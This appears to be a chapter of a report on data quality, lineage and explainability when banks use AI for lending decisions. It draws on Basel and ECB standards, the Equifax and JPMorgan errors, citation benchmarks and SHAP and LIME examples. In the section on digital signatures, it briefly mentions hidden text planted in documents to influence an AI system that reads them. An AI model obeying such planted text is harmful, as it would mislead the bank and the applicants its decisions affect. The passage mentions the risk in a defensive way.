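The Committee had reports to boards and senior managers in mind, but the same idea demands much more accuracy when applied to a single loan. An error of €200 is immaterial to a board reviewing a portfolio worth billions, but it is material to an applicant if it turns her traffic light from green to red.

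### A correct record and an accurate model

Crisanto and colleagues separate two meanings of "accuracy" that are easy to confuse. In data protection, accuracy means that the data about a person are correct and complete. Statistical accuracy is how often an AI system predicts the right outcome on test data, which are past cases with known results.

When a vendor tells a bank that its credit model is 94% accurate, it means the accuracy of the model's predictions. A loan officer can't tell from that figure whether the €5,200 on her screen is the applicant's real income. The model can even make a correct prediction from a wrong record by luck. Correcting records and improving the model are separate jobs, usually done by different people.

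Crisanto and colleagues add that the data protection principle doesn't require 100% statistical accuracy, and that how accurate a system needs to be depends on the context. A perfect result often means that developers have fitted the model so closely to their data that it will do worse on new applicants, a problem called overfitting.

Faulty records can also distort a model's measured statistical accuracy. If the test data include repaid loans that the collections department marked as defaults, a model that reproduces those mistakes will do well in the test. A bank should therefore check its test data at least as carefully as its case data, because every later claim about the model's accuracy depends on the test data.

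Crisanto and colleagues write that people still dispute whether a default risk that a model infers about a borrower counts as new personal data, though a former advisory body of EU data protection authorities took the view that it does. If it does, a customer might ask the bank to correct her score. She can show that an input was wrong, but if the model gives her a 10% risk of default and she repays, that doesn't show the model was wrong, since nine in ten such borrowers should repay. To show that the 10% was wrong, someone would have to check what share of a large group of borrowers with the same score defaulted.

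### Which gaps should stop a case?

A bank that stopped every incomplete file would stop about 215 of the 1,000 in the example above. It can reduce that number by deciding which fields are critical.

The ECB defines "critical data elements" as the items that go into a key risk indicator and have a direct or significant effect on it. The ECB means indicators for a whole bank, but a lending team can apply the same idea to a loan. The team changes one field at a time, within a plausible range, and checks whether the traffic light changes. The light will often change with the income but not with the phone number. If only four of the 12 fields are critical, about 78 files in 1,000 stop because of a gap in at least one of them. Nearly 140 others continue with a gap in another field, which the file should show.

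Staff can use the same check to decide what to do about a missing value in a single file. Suppose a bank requires applicants to have €1,200 a month left after paying rent and the new loan instalment of €400. One file doesn't give the rent, but rents in the area run from €600 to €1,400. An applicant who earns €3,200 passes at either end of that range, so the bank can use an estimate and label it as one. An applicant who earns €2,700 passes with the low rent and fails with the high one. Any estimate would decide her case, so somebody has to ask her what she pays.

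BCBS 239 allows banks to use expert judgement in place of complete and accurate data only as an exception. Staff have to document what they did clearly enough for someone independent to review it. In a loan file, this would mean noting who estimated a rent and how.

A bank shouldn't use the same rule to fill gaps in data when it calculates its capital and when it decides on a loan. The ECB wants banks to add a margin of conservatism to their risk calculations if faulty data might lead them to underestimate a risk. That makes sense for capital, because holding slightly too much is safer than holding too little. But a cautious assumption may be unfair to an individual applicant. "No income" is the most conservative value the software could have entered for the man with severance pay, and he would have lost the loan because of it.

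Once a bank knows which fields are critical, it can set thresholds for them. The ECB expects banks to define data quality indicators with tolerance levels, and to have written procedures for when data fall outside them, but it doesn't tell lending teams which levels to choose. One way to choose is to estimate how many decisions the errors change. If a bank receives 10,000 applications a year, 3% have a wrong income, and one in five of those errors changes the outcome, then 60 applicants a year get the wrong decision. Cutting the error rate to 1% would prevent 40 of those wrong decisions. Managers can weigh that benefit against the cost of verifying more incomes, which they couldn't do if they knew only that 97% of incomes were correct.

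Banks also need reconciliation, which the BIS text defines as comparing items or outcomes and explaining the differences. Suppose the branches sent 1,000 applications to the scoring system and it received 994. Four customers had withdrawn, so someone has to find the other two applications. Staff should also compare the applications' ID numbers, because the totals can match even when one application is missing and another is counted twice.

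BCBS 239 also encourages banks to work towards a single authoritative data source for each type of risk. A single source prevents two departments from using different incomes for the same customer. But it can lead staff to stop checking the data, as it did with JPMorgan's "golden source" feeds.

When staff find a fault, the ECB wants it recorded in a register with its severity, cause, measured impact, a deadline, and evidence of when someone fixed it. In the couple's case, the first loan officer to notice the missing severance field could have got the form changed. Without such a register, each officer has to catch the omission separately for each couple.

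### How well do banks meet the standard?

The Basel Committee wrote BCBS 239 after the financial crisis that began in 2007, which had shown that banks' computer systems were inadequate for managing their risks. It is mainly about risk data aggregation, which means collecting figures from across a bank and adding them up. For example, a bank should be able to say quickly how much one large company owes in total to the bank's branches and subsidiaries. Crisanto and colleagues write that the largest international banks were supposed to comply fully by early 2016.

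The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) covers 31 global systemically important banks, which supervisors rated using data from June 2022. Only two banks fully complied with all the principles, and there was no principle that all 31 fully met.

Only two of the 31 banks complied fully, but most were rated either fully or largely compliant, and "largely" means that they had only minor work left. In the previous report, from 2020, no bank had complied fully. However, average ratings for timeliness and for the accuracy of risk reports fell between 2019 and 2022, and one bank dropped to the lowest rating for governance. The Basel Committee cautions that some supervisors had begun to inspect more intensively and that the pandemic had exposed weaknesses. Some of the decline may therefore reflect closer inspection of data that had always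 been poor.

The causes were mostly long-standing. Banks had fragmented systems, some decades old, and relied on manual work to connect them. Several had no common data definitions and no complete data lineage. Many had started improvement programmes but gave them too little money or board attention.

The most recent account is the Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a January newsletter based on discussions with supervisors and banks. It contains no new ratings, so it can't show whether more than two banks now comply. It reports that banks still find lineage difficult and that some still struggle to produce an accurate report at short notice in a crisis. AI could help with this work, but the Committee says that adoption is at an early stage and that AI output itself depends on high-quality data.

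All this evidence is about risk reports at very large banks. It applies only indirectly to loan files, which often draw on the same systems. If a bank can't add up what a customer owes across its subsidiaries, a loan officer in one subsidiary may not see what the customer owes the others.

### What the ECB has done since its guide

The ECB examined 25 large banks in a review that began in 2016 and found that none fully followed BCBS 239. Many needed at least 40 working days to produce a monthly risk report, so managers would have read January's figures around the end of March. In 2019, the ECB sent a letter to all the large banks it supervises. By the time it published its guide in May 2024, it considered their progress "generally insufficient".

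The guide sets minimum expectations in seven areas and focuses on senior management, because the ECB concluded that weak leadership and poor project management were root causes of the delay. The ECB expects one or two members of each bank's top management to be responsible for the data framework. Banks that keep missing deadlines can face sanctions or higher capital requirements, and in severe cases the responsible managers can lose their positions. The ECB says the guide adds no new legal requirements.

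Two years later the problem is still there. The ECB (2025) announced a renewed focus on "long-standing deficiencies" in banks' risk reporting and related systems in the results of its annual review for 2025. In *EZB*, a Dow Jones report from November on the latest review of 108 large banks, Bentzien (2026) writes that poor data quality, weak IT architecture and too much manual work still hinder effective risk management.

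According to *EZB*, a Reuters report (Becker, 2026), the ECB imposed new qualitative measures on 78 banks in 2026 as part of the same review, and the number of such measures was about 50% lower than the year before. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that banks had fewer weaknesses. The ECB said that it now gives priority to material weaknesses, so it may have let smaller ones go without a formal measure. Risk data aggregation and reporting was still among the main deficiencies that the new measures addressed.

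The ECB's record suggests that publishing standards doesn't by itself produce good data. Thirteen years after BCBS 239 was published, a reviewer at a large European bank shouldn't assume that the figures on the screen meet it.

### Documents, old policies and synthetic data

Generative AI makes data quality harder to measure because much of its input isn't organized into fields. In a 2025 survey by the Institute of International Finance and EY, which Crisanto and colleagues cite, 79% of financial institutions named data quality as a key barrier to putting AI into operation.

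Staff can check whether a loan form is complete by looking for empty boxes, but a folder of contracts, emails and annual reports has no boxes, so the bank has to list the facts it needs. For a credit paper, the list might include the latest audited accounts, the auditor's opinion, and all existing loans with their repayment dates. Staff can then take a sample of folders and measure how often the AI system found each fact and how often it copied the fact correctly. Measuring these separately is useful because a system that misses one loan in ten needs a different remedy from one that misreads repayment dates.

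Outdated documents cause a different kind of error. If a bank lowers its maximum mortgage from 90% to 80% of a property's value but leaves the old policy in the folder that the AI system searches, a draft credit paper could quote the 90% limit word for word, with a correct reference, and still be wrong. An analyst who checks the quotation against the document won't catch the error, because the two match.

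Crisanto and colleagues describe better management of metadata, the information about a document such as its owner and its creation and update dates. The update date isn't enough for policies, because it changes even when someone corrects a typo. Each policy also needs the dates it takes effect and expires. The bank can then count the expired policies that the AI system can still reach. That number should be zero unless someone is deliberately researching an old decision.

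Conflicting versions are worse when the software mixes them. Suppose a company first reports a profit of €4 million and debts of €10 million, then corrects the figures to €2 million and €12 million. Its debt is 2.5 times its profit in the first version and six times in the second. If the software's draft takes the profit from the old accounts and the debt from the new ones, it will give a ratio of three, which matches neither version. An unsigned draft of the accounts can be newer than the signed version, so always using the newest file isn't reliable. Someone at the bank has to mark which version counts, and the system should report a conflict when nobody has done so.

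The bank can do much less about the data that developers used to train a general-purpose model. Crisanto and colleagues note that the sources of these data are often opaque or unavailable, and that generative AI will produce some false statements even when its training data are of high quality. A bank can still test such a model on its own past cases, where it knows the right answers, but this measures the output and won't reveal which training data caused an error.

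Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the statistical properties of real ones. A bank can use them to test software without exposing customers' details, or to add examples where real ones are scarce. But research by Shumailov and colleagues, which Crisanto and colleagues cite, found that indiscriminate training on AI-generated content damages models irreversibly and makes them worse at predicting unlikely events. Those findings concern generative models trained indiscriminately, so they don't rule out using a carefully designed set of synthetic loan records.

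They do point to a risk for unusual borrowers. If a bank has real records for only three parents on leave, it can generate 3,000 synthetic ones, but these will contain no more evidence about repayment than the three real ones. The training set would then pass the simple test of representativeness in the table above. A bank should therefore label synthetic records, leave them out when it measures representativeness, and run the final test of a credit model on real borrowers.

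### Perfect data don't exist

A banker could object that no bank will ever have perfect data, and that lending would stop if reviewers had to wait for them. The evidence supports the claim that perfect data are out of reach. According to the Basel Committee, even the banks that come closest to meeting BCBS 239 still have difficulties, because their products, systems and customers keep changing. The ECB accepts that better data require a large investment, and adds that banks rarely keep systematic records of what poor data cost them. That makes it hard to prove whether the investment pays off.

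The standards allow for imperfect data. Under BCBS 239, supervisors expect data to be "materially complete", with any exceptions identified and explained, and they want decision-makers to know about the data's limitations. The EU AI Act requires data to be error-free only "to the best extent possible". The Basel Committee newsletter suggests taking more care with an output when the data behind it have known shortcomings. A loan officer could do this if the file showed that nobody had verified the income.

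This answer to the banker works well for faults the bank has measured. It doesn't help with a fact that no one thought to ask for, since a bank can't disclose a gap it doesn't know about. The bank can look for such gaps by reading what loan officers write when they override the software and what refused customers say when they complain. If several mention severance pay, for example, the form needs a field for it.

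Disclosure also has to reach the right person in a form she can use. A board that learns 3% of recorded incomes are wrong can, for instance, pay for more checks. A loan officer can use the same figure to estimate that about 30 of her next 1,000 files contain a wrong income, but she can't tell which ones. To check the file in front of her, she has to be able to trace the income on her screen back to the payslip.

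## How can an AI output be traced to its sources?

An applicant's income usually goes through only a few steps between the payslip and the loan officer's screen. A company's debt figure goes through more before it reaches a credit committee, and any of them can change it.

Suppose a credit analyst uses generative AI to draft a paper on a company that wants a loan. The company's balance sheet shows €8,200,000 of bank loans and €4,600,000 of other liabilities. Note 14 splits the other liabilities into a shareholder loan of 3,800 and customer deposits of 800. The note is headed "in thousands of euros", so the shareholder loan is €3.8 million. Together with the bank loans, that makes €12 million of debt, six times the company's annual profit of €2 million.

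An employee scans the accounts, and extraction software copies the figures into a database. The software reads the rows of note 14 but drops the heading, so the database holds a shareholder loan of €3,800. The AI system retrieves both loans, adds them up and drafts a sentence that puts total debt at €8.2 million, or 4.1 times profit. If the bank's limit is five times profit, the company passes when it should fail.

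The analyst might have noticed a shareholder loan of €3,800, but the addition and the rounding have hidden it.

| Link | What to record | Who answers for it | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Company, financial year, draft or signed version, sender, date received | The company's directors | Compare with a copy from the auditor |
| Scan | File, number of pages, date, employee | The document team | Count the pages and see whether headings are legible |
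| Extraction | Value, unit, page and position, software version | The team that runs the software | Add up the note and compare the total with the balance sheet |
| Database | Value, unit, earlier values, who changed them and when | The owner of the database | Compare with last year's figure |
| Retrieval | Search, records found, their versions, time | The owner of the AI system | Confirm the company, year and version |
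| Sentence in the draft | Text, model version, instructions, sources cited | The analyst who signs the paper | Open note 14 and recalculate the total |

This error is easiest to catch at extraction. Note 14 adds up to 4,600 and the balance sheet has 4,600,000, so a simple program can detect the missing factor of 1,000. A check in the database could also catch it if last year's loan was €3,900,000, because a 99.9% drop is large enough to flag. The retrieval check can't help, because the system found the right record but the figure in it was wrong.

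The analyst will catch the error only if she opens the accounts themselves. If clicking the figure takes her to the database, she will find €3,800 there and may take it as confirmation.

### What later steps can't restore

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, gives a mathematical reason for going back to the source. Han models a decision as a series of steps, each of which sees only the output of the step before. The information about the original case that survives to the end then has an upper limit:

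I(C;Y) ≤ η₂ × η₃ × … × η_N × I(C;S₁).

C is the case, S₁ is the output of the first step and Y is the final action. I(C;Y) measures how much can be learned about the case from the action, and each η, a number between 0 and 1, is the largest share of information about the case that a step can pass on. If three later steps each have an η of 0.8, at most about 51% (0.8³ = 0.512) of the information S₁ contains about the case can reach the final action.

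A bank can't easily measure η for its own software, so the formula is more useful as a warning than as a calculation. If extraction loses the word "thousands", no later step can recover it from the number alone. But this limit applies only when each step works solely from the output of the one before it. An analyst who opens note 14, or a program that compares the note with the balance sheet, brings back the lost information.

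Summaries carry the same risk. Some banks let one AI agent collect an applicant's data, another assess the risk and a third recommend a decision. A single unrecorded handoff between these agents is enough to break the audit trail. If the risk agent's summary leaves out an important detail about income, the last agent can write a convincing explanation that cannot be traced to the application. Han points out that a bank can summarise data and still audit the decision, as long as it keeps any important details the summary leaves out.

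### Records that lead back to the source

A lineage record for the shareholder loan should let someone follow the figure from the draft to note 14. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general model for such records called PROV. It uses three basic concepts:

- An entity is a thing, such as the scan or the extracted figure.
- An activity is something that uses or produces entities, such as running the extraction software.
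- An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with responsibility for an activity or entity. It doesn't have to be an AI agent.

The records then link these. For the shareholder loan, they would show that the extraction used the scan and generated the figure 3,800, that the figure derives from the scan, and that the document team ran the extraction. Similar links would connect the figure to the database entry and the sentence in the draft.

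Staff can follow the links in both directions. The analyst traces the sentence back to the accounts. If the document team discovers that version 4.2 of its software drops headings, the team can trace forward from that version to every figure it extracted and every credit paper that used one of those figures. Without these records, the team could not tell which loans the fault affected.

These links don't make the figure correct. But if the record has a separate field for the unit, staff and software can detect a missing unit by looking for an empty field.

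Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, extend lineage beyond the data. Their "decision–action lineage" runs from the source through retrieval and recommendation to the decision, the action and its effects, with one entry for every handoff between AI agents. The term is their own, not an established standard. With this extension, a bank's record also shows what the analyst changed in the draft and what the committee decided.

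### Versions, fingerprints and signatures

A version number identifies which edition of a document or program produced a figure. A bank also needs several timestamps, because a company's accounts may describe its position on 31 December, reach the bank on 10 April and enter a credit paper on 20 May. If the company corrects its accounts on 2 June, the timestamps show that the analyst could not have known about the correction in May.

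A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. The widely used method SHA-256 produces a hash of 64 characters, however long the file is. If someone changes one digit in the accounts, the hash changes completely. The bank can store the hash when the accounts arrive and calculate it again a year later. If the two match, the file is almost certainly unchanged.

The hash has to be stored out of reach of anyone who could alter the file, or that person could replace both. A hash also identifies a file, not its meaning, so two scans of the same sheet of paper will normally have different hashes, although an accountant would call them the same document.

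A digital signature also identifies the signer. The auditor's software signs the hash of the accounts with a private key, which only the auditor should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature. If the check succeeds, the holder of the private key signed this file and nobody has changed it since.

A valid signature still leaves a lot unproven. The auditor may have missed an error in the accounts, or a thief may have stolen the key. An old version of the accounts still has a valid signature after the company issues a new version. The signature covers the accounts but not the database, so it can't show what happened during extraction. If the document team signed its own output, the €3,800 would also have a valid signature.

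Forged documents show this limit most clearly. If an applicant submits a forged payslip, the bank can hash and timestamp the scan and later confirm that the file hasn't changed, but it would need to ask the employer to find out that the payslip is forged. Someone may also hide text in a genuine-looking document to influence an AI system that reads it. Lineage can't prevent this, but it lets staff find the outputs that used the document.

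### Correct files, wrong scores

Equifax, a US credit bureau, sent lenders wrong credit scores for about three weeks in 2022. The errors began on 17 March with a code change on a server that calculates the scores, according to a consent order from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025).

The server calculates date-dependent facts about each borrower, such as whether she has ever been 60 days late on a credit card. After the change, it calculated some of these facts from a fixed date instead of the current one. Scoring models then used the wrong facts and produced wrong scores. Equifax also sold some of the facts, so other companies that used them in their own scores may have got wrong results.

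The error lasted until 8 April. Equifax's own analysis showed that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into a live system. It fined the company $15 million for this and for failures in how Equifax handled consumers' disputes, according to the CFPB's summary, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*.

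Equifax has maintained that the information in people's credit files did not change, ConsumerAffairs reports in *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026). A loan officer who compared an applicant's file with her payslips and bank statements could therefore have found no errors in it, even if the score was wrong. A digital signature wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because Equifax itself had issued the wrong scores and nobody had altered them in transit.

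Lenders learned about the error only that summer, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*. Equifax acknowledged a "coding issue" in a public statement on 2 August, as Singhal (2022) reported in *Equifax provided inaccurate credit scores for millions of consumers seeking loans*. Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that corrected their customers' rates, and dozens did so.

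A lender had to find the affected loans before it could correct them. If it had stored the date and time of each score with the application, it could quickly list every decision based on a score from those three weeks. If it had stored only the score, it would have had to rely on Equifax to identify those decisions.

Equifax was much better placed to catch the error. It could have calculated scores for a fixed set of invented borrowers before and after the code change and investigated every difference. In a settlement with New York, it agreed to update its rules for controlling such changes and to improve training, according to Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025).

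In the private litigation, a federal court gave preliminary approval on 17 August 2026 to a $100 million settlement covering about four million people, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). Equifax denies wrongdoing and has said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores changed by 25 points or more. That figure is compatible with the CFPB's 139,000 if many of the other scores went up.

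### A risk figure made by copy and paste

Code changes usually leave some record. When people copy numbers between spreadsheets by hand, there may be none.

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed up to $350 billion of the bank's assets. It measured risk partly by value at risk, the estimated loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. In January 2012, the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit of $95 million, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The office's chief risk officer told his superior that a new model would soon cut the figure for its main credit portfolio by 44%, to $57 million.

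JPMorgan's new model ran on a series of spreadsheets that staff had to complete by copying and pasting, according to the bank's own report, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. Staff also had to upload key trading data by hand every day, according to the Senate report quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. ISG's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013) reports that the bank's reviewers called the process "error prone".

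To measure how much a rate had changed, one spreadsheet mistakenly divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 4% to 5%, the right answer is 1 ÷ 4.5, or about 22%, but the spreadsheet gave 1 ÷ 9, or about 11%. JPMorgan's report, quoted in *The Importance of Excel* (2013), concluded that this error probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the value at risk.

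A manager who read the final figure could not see the division. With a lineage record, he could have traced the figure to the spreadsheet and the version of its formula, and recalculating one day's result from the original prices would have exposed the mistake. The reviewers had noticed the manual process before the launch but approved the model anyway. They said that someone should automate the process, but nobody had done so by the time the losses became public.

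The spreadsheet doesn't explain the whole loss of more than $6 billion. The Subcommittee found that the portfolio had exceeded every risk limit it examined, and that staff had disputed the measures instead of reducing the risk. People also have little reason to trace a low figure if they hoped for one, and the Subcommittee found that a key reason for developing the new model was to produce lower figures.

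### Does the cited page support the sentence?

AI systems that draft credit papers can add a reference to each sentence. These references resemble lineage records but are weaker evidence of where the content came from. Software creates a lineage record by logging what happened, whereas the model may have written the reference along with the sentence, so both can be wrong in the same way.

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for long reports that AI systems write from many sources, includes a procedure for checking references. The checker compares one claim with the cited passage and gives one of four main verdicts. The passage has to match the claim's scale, dates and conditions, so a passage about a different year or unit isn't enough to support it. The table applies those verdicts to the company in the example.

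| Sentence in the draft | What the cited page contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bank loans are €8.2 million | Bank loans of €8,200,000 | Supported |
| Bank loans of €8.2 million fall due in 2029 | The amount but no date | Partial |
| The shareholder loan is €3,800 | 3,800 under the heading "in thousands of euros" | Contradicted |
| Customer deposits are €0.8 million | The file won't open | Insufficient material |

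*CompareDR* treats the truth of a claim separately from the completeness of its reference. If the loan contract shows that the loans fall due in 2029, the sentence in the second row is true, but its reference is still incomplete. The checker may not use the contract to repair the reference. This strictness makes sense in a bank, where the next person to read the paper will look for the date on the cited page and not find it.

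*GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 language models and found that between 14.23% and 94.93% of the scholarly references they produced were invalid, depending on the model. Letting the models search online didn't consistently reduce the errors.

Those rates are a poor guide to credit papers, because a bank can require its AI system to cite only files in a particular folder, and a simple program can reject a reference to a file that doesn't exist. It is harder to catch a reference to a real page that doesn't support the sentence. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) cites a benchmark called ALCE, in which even the best systems gave complete supporting references for only about half of their answers. That result is weak evidence about current models because ALCE dates from 2023.

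ALCE also measures two kinds of citation error that a bank can already count. Recall falls when a sentence lacks a reference it needs, and precision falls when the system adds references that don't help. *FinLFQA* (2025), a test of long answers to financial questions, includes an example of both. When asked about two companies' assets, a model cited only one of the two passages it needed for one company and added two irrelevant passages for the other. An analyst checking those references would have spent time on the irrelevant passages and missed one needed to support the answer.

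The quality of the source matters too, because a page can fully support a sentence and still be unreliable. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which compares AI-written investment reports with those of professional analysts, also counts how often the AI cites untrustworthy websites.

These studies test different tasks, so a bank has to measure the error rate of its own system. Staff could take a random sample of sentences from past drafts and give each reference one of the four verdicts. Even if the error rate is low, analysts still need to check the references. If 3% of references fail, a credit paper with 60 references will contain nearly two bad ones on average.

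When a reference fails, someone has to find out where the error started. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) studies this for reports produced by several AI agents, where a writing agent relies on a plan and research notes from other agents. People who judge a sentence receive the plan and the notes, so they can see whether a note was already wrong or the writing agent misread it. They also have to check which note a reference number comes from, because each note has its own list of sources and reference 3 may be a different document in each.

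### Letting AI check the references

A bank could have a second AI model check every reference in a draft. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that small models built to compare a claim with a passage perform as well as large ones at a fraction of the cost. A bank could therefore realistically check all 60 references in a credit paper automatically.

Finding errors in a financial document is harder without a specific claim to check. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested language models on 973 financial documents in which experts had marked 4,123 errors. Recent models had significant difficulty finding them, particularly when the financial logic was complex. Newer models may do better, so a bank should run a similar test on its own documents before relying on a model.

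The source material the bank gives the checking model matters even more than the model's quality. If the model gets the database record, it will compare €3,800 in the draft with €3,800 in the record and approve the reference. If it gets the page with note 14, including the heading, it may notice that the figure should be in thousands.

### When a vendor changes the model

Even with a perfect record of the accounts, the bank may be unable to reproduce the draft, because an outside vendor can replace the model while the bank's settings stay the same.

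Han tested how much the model version affects decisions, using 32 invented cases from lending, trading, money-laundering checks and portfolio management. He ran each case three times on four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days and compared the most frequent decisions with those of the first release. The second release matched in all 32 cases, but after that the number of matches fell to 29. Every changed decision was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy".

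The new decisions may have been better, but the change still matters to a customer who asks in December why the bank refused her in June. The current model may not refuse her, and any explanation based on it will describe how it works, not why the earlier model refused her. In a separate experiment with real credit data, a routine model update moved one applicant's score by only 0.0092, enough to take it across the approval threshold.

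Vendors can also remove the settings that make answers repeatable. One is temperature, which controls how much chance influences a model's wording. Han found that Claude Opus 5 now rejects requests that set temperature to zero. A small model on a local computer, with its version and temperature fixed, gave its usual decision in all 320 runs. A vendor-hosted model departed from its usual decision once in 320 runs, even though Han had fixed its temperature and release date. He treats this as proof only that exact repetition isn't guaranteed, since a single case can't show how often this happens.

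An auditor needs the original log of a decision, because a new run can reach the same decision through different recorded steps. When Han passed the 32 cases through chains of AI agents several times, the recorded steps differed between runs in every case, but the final decision stayed the same in seven and differed in the other 25.

These experiments are small and, apart from the credit data, use invented cases. They come from one researcher's preprint, and each new Claude release may have changed in several ways at once. But the experiments show that recording a model's name isn't enough to reconstruct an old decision.

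### What a bank can do when it can't look inside

A bank can ask a vendor which countries, years and kinds of borrower its training data cover, where the data came from and about any known gaps. A company that built a credit model from loan records should be able to answer. The bank can also ask for notice before each update and for access to the old version during a changeover. A small bank may have little power to insist on answers, and Crisanto and colleagues warn that the data are often even harder to see because a few providers dominate the market.

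Crisanto and colleagues found in March 2026 that, for AI, financial authorities mostly rely on existing guidance on data, models and outsourcing, and that their expectations about AI data are not fully consistent. The researchers suggest that supervisors issue guidance tailored to AI data.

A problem at one supplier can also affect many lenders if they all depend on it. Han examined 24.4 million US mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023. Each year, two systems owned by government-sponsored mortgage companies evaluated between 77.7% and 90.0% of the applications that were assessed automatically. The data show how widely lenders share suppliers, but not whether an update has ever left lenders unable to explain their decisions.

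A bank can detect many unannounced updates without the vendor's help by running the same set of past cases through the AI every week. If an update changes 1% of decisions, a random set of 100 cases has a 63% chance of including at least one changed decision, and a set of 300 has a 95% chance. Adding applicants who barely passed or failed makes the test more sensitive, because a small change in score is more likely to reverse their decisions. Staff should compare the decisions case by case. In Han's experiment, the third and fourth releases changed different cases, which a total would have hidden.

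The bank can also keep its own evidence: the documents it gave the system, the exact instructions, the version the vendor reported, the full output and every handoff between AI agents. Han notes that this doesn't require the vendor's cooperation. The evidence shows what the bank relied on, but not why the model produced a particular sentence.

If that isn't enough for an important decision, the bank can run a model on its own computers and keep a copy of each version, though it may have to accept a less capable model. The bank can also limit what the vendor's model does. A model that only drafts credit papers needs less evidence behind it than one that refuses loans, provided the analyst can open the source page for each figure. She can then correct the shareholder loan from note 14 without knowing how the vendor trained its model.

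## What must an AI output tell its reader?

The analyst can correct the shareholder loan figure once she opens note 14, but first she needs a reason to check it. A credit paper can contain dozens of figures, and a loan officer often has customers waiting. Neither the analyst nor the loan officer can check everything, so they mostly check what the output draws their attention to.

A score or a traffic light alone gives them no such direction. A reviewer needs five things beside the result.

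| Beside the result | Example on a loan officer's screen | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Main reasons | High credit use took 45 points off the score | Compare the reasons with what she knows about the applicant |
| Confidence | About 20 in 100 applicants with this score default | Judge how much contrary evidence should change her mind |
| Source and age of key data | Income from a payslip dated March | Ask for a newer payslip |
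| Missing or estimated values | Income missing, average used instead | Ask the applicant what he earns |
| Cases the system wasn't built for | Very few parents on leave in the training data | Pass the case to a risk analyst |

Banks and researchers have put most of their effort into explaining the main reasons for an output. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), another paper from the Financial Stability Institute, distinguishes between interpretable and explainable models. A model is interpretable if a person can understand its inner workings, as with a short decision tree. It is explainable if someone can at least give reasons for its output. Large neural networks aren't interpretable, so banks use separate software to work out reasons for their outputs afterwards. According to a 2024 survey that the paper cites, the most widely used methods among UK financial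 firms are SHAP and other measures of how much each input matters.

### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a form of feature attribution. It takes the difference between one applicant's score and the average score, and divides it among the facts the model used. Suppose a bank calculates scores like this:

score = 600 + 0.02 × (income − 3,000) − 1.5 × (credit use − 40).

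Income is in euros per month, and credit use is the percentage of available credit the applicant has drawn. The average applicant earns €3,000, uses 40% of available credit and scores 600. The bank approves scores of 580 or more.

An applicant who earns €4,500 gains 0.02 × 1,500 = 30 points for income. He uses 70% of his credit, so he loses 1.5 × 30 = 45 points. He scores 600 + 30 − 45 = 585 and passes. Because this formula only adds separate effects, the SHAP values are +30 for income and −45 for credit use.

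Machine-learning models often combine facts in ways that are harder to separate. Suppose another model gives everyone 600 points but takes off 60 if both income is below €2,500 and credit use is above 60%. An applicant with an income of €2,000 and credit use of 75% scores 540. To divide the lost 60 points between the two facts, SHAP starts from a typical applicant and changes one fact at a time. If income changes first, the score stays at 600, and the change in credit use then takes off 60 points. If credit use changes first, the change in income takes off the 60 points. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each fact −30. In practice, the software usually compares an applicant with many others rather than one typical person. A model with 18 inputs has about 6.4 quadrillion orders, so the software uses shortcuts to avoid working through them all.

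A loan officer could easily misread that −30 as the number of points the applicant would get back with a higher income. If the applicant earned €2,500, he would get back all 60.

### An explanation that hides a missing income

Now suppose the applicant who earns €4,500 has no income in his file, and the software fills the gap with the average.

| | True income | Missing income, filled with the average |
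|---|---|---|
| Income the model uses | €4,500 | €3,000 |
| Points for income | +30 | 0 |
| Points for credit use | −45 | −45 |
| Score | 585 | 555 |
| Result at a cut-off of 580 | Approve | Refuse |

The applicant would have passed if the bank had recorded his income. The explanation for the refusal describes the calculation accurately, but a loan officer who reads it will conclude that the applicant failed because of his credit use and that income played no part.

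Income gets zero points in the explanation because SHAP measures influence against the average, so in this formula any value that the software replaces with the average has no influence. Someone who really earns €3,000 would get the same explanation. If the software had entered an income of zero instead, the score would have dropped to 495 and the explanation would have shown −60 points for income. That would treat the applicant worse, but the loan officer would be more likely to notice the substitution.

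A counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision, could help by luck. If the software reports that the applicant would pass with an income of €4,250, he can reply that he already earns more than that. But if it reports that he would pass with credit use of 53%, he might spend months paying off debt when the actual problem is an error in the bank's records.

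When the software fills in a missing income figure, it has to save a plain note that the figure was missing. The loan officer can rely only on that note.

### Three methods, three answers

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. For the applicant who scored 540, LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual explanation can each give a different answer.

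| Method | What it measures | Answer for an income of €2,000 and credit use of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Each fact's share of the difference from a typical applicant | Income −30, credit use −30 |
| LIME | The effect of small changes to this applicant's data | Income 0, credit use 0 |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change that reverses the decision | An income of €2,500, or credit use of 60% |

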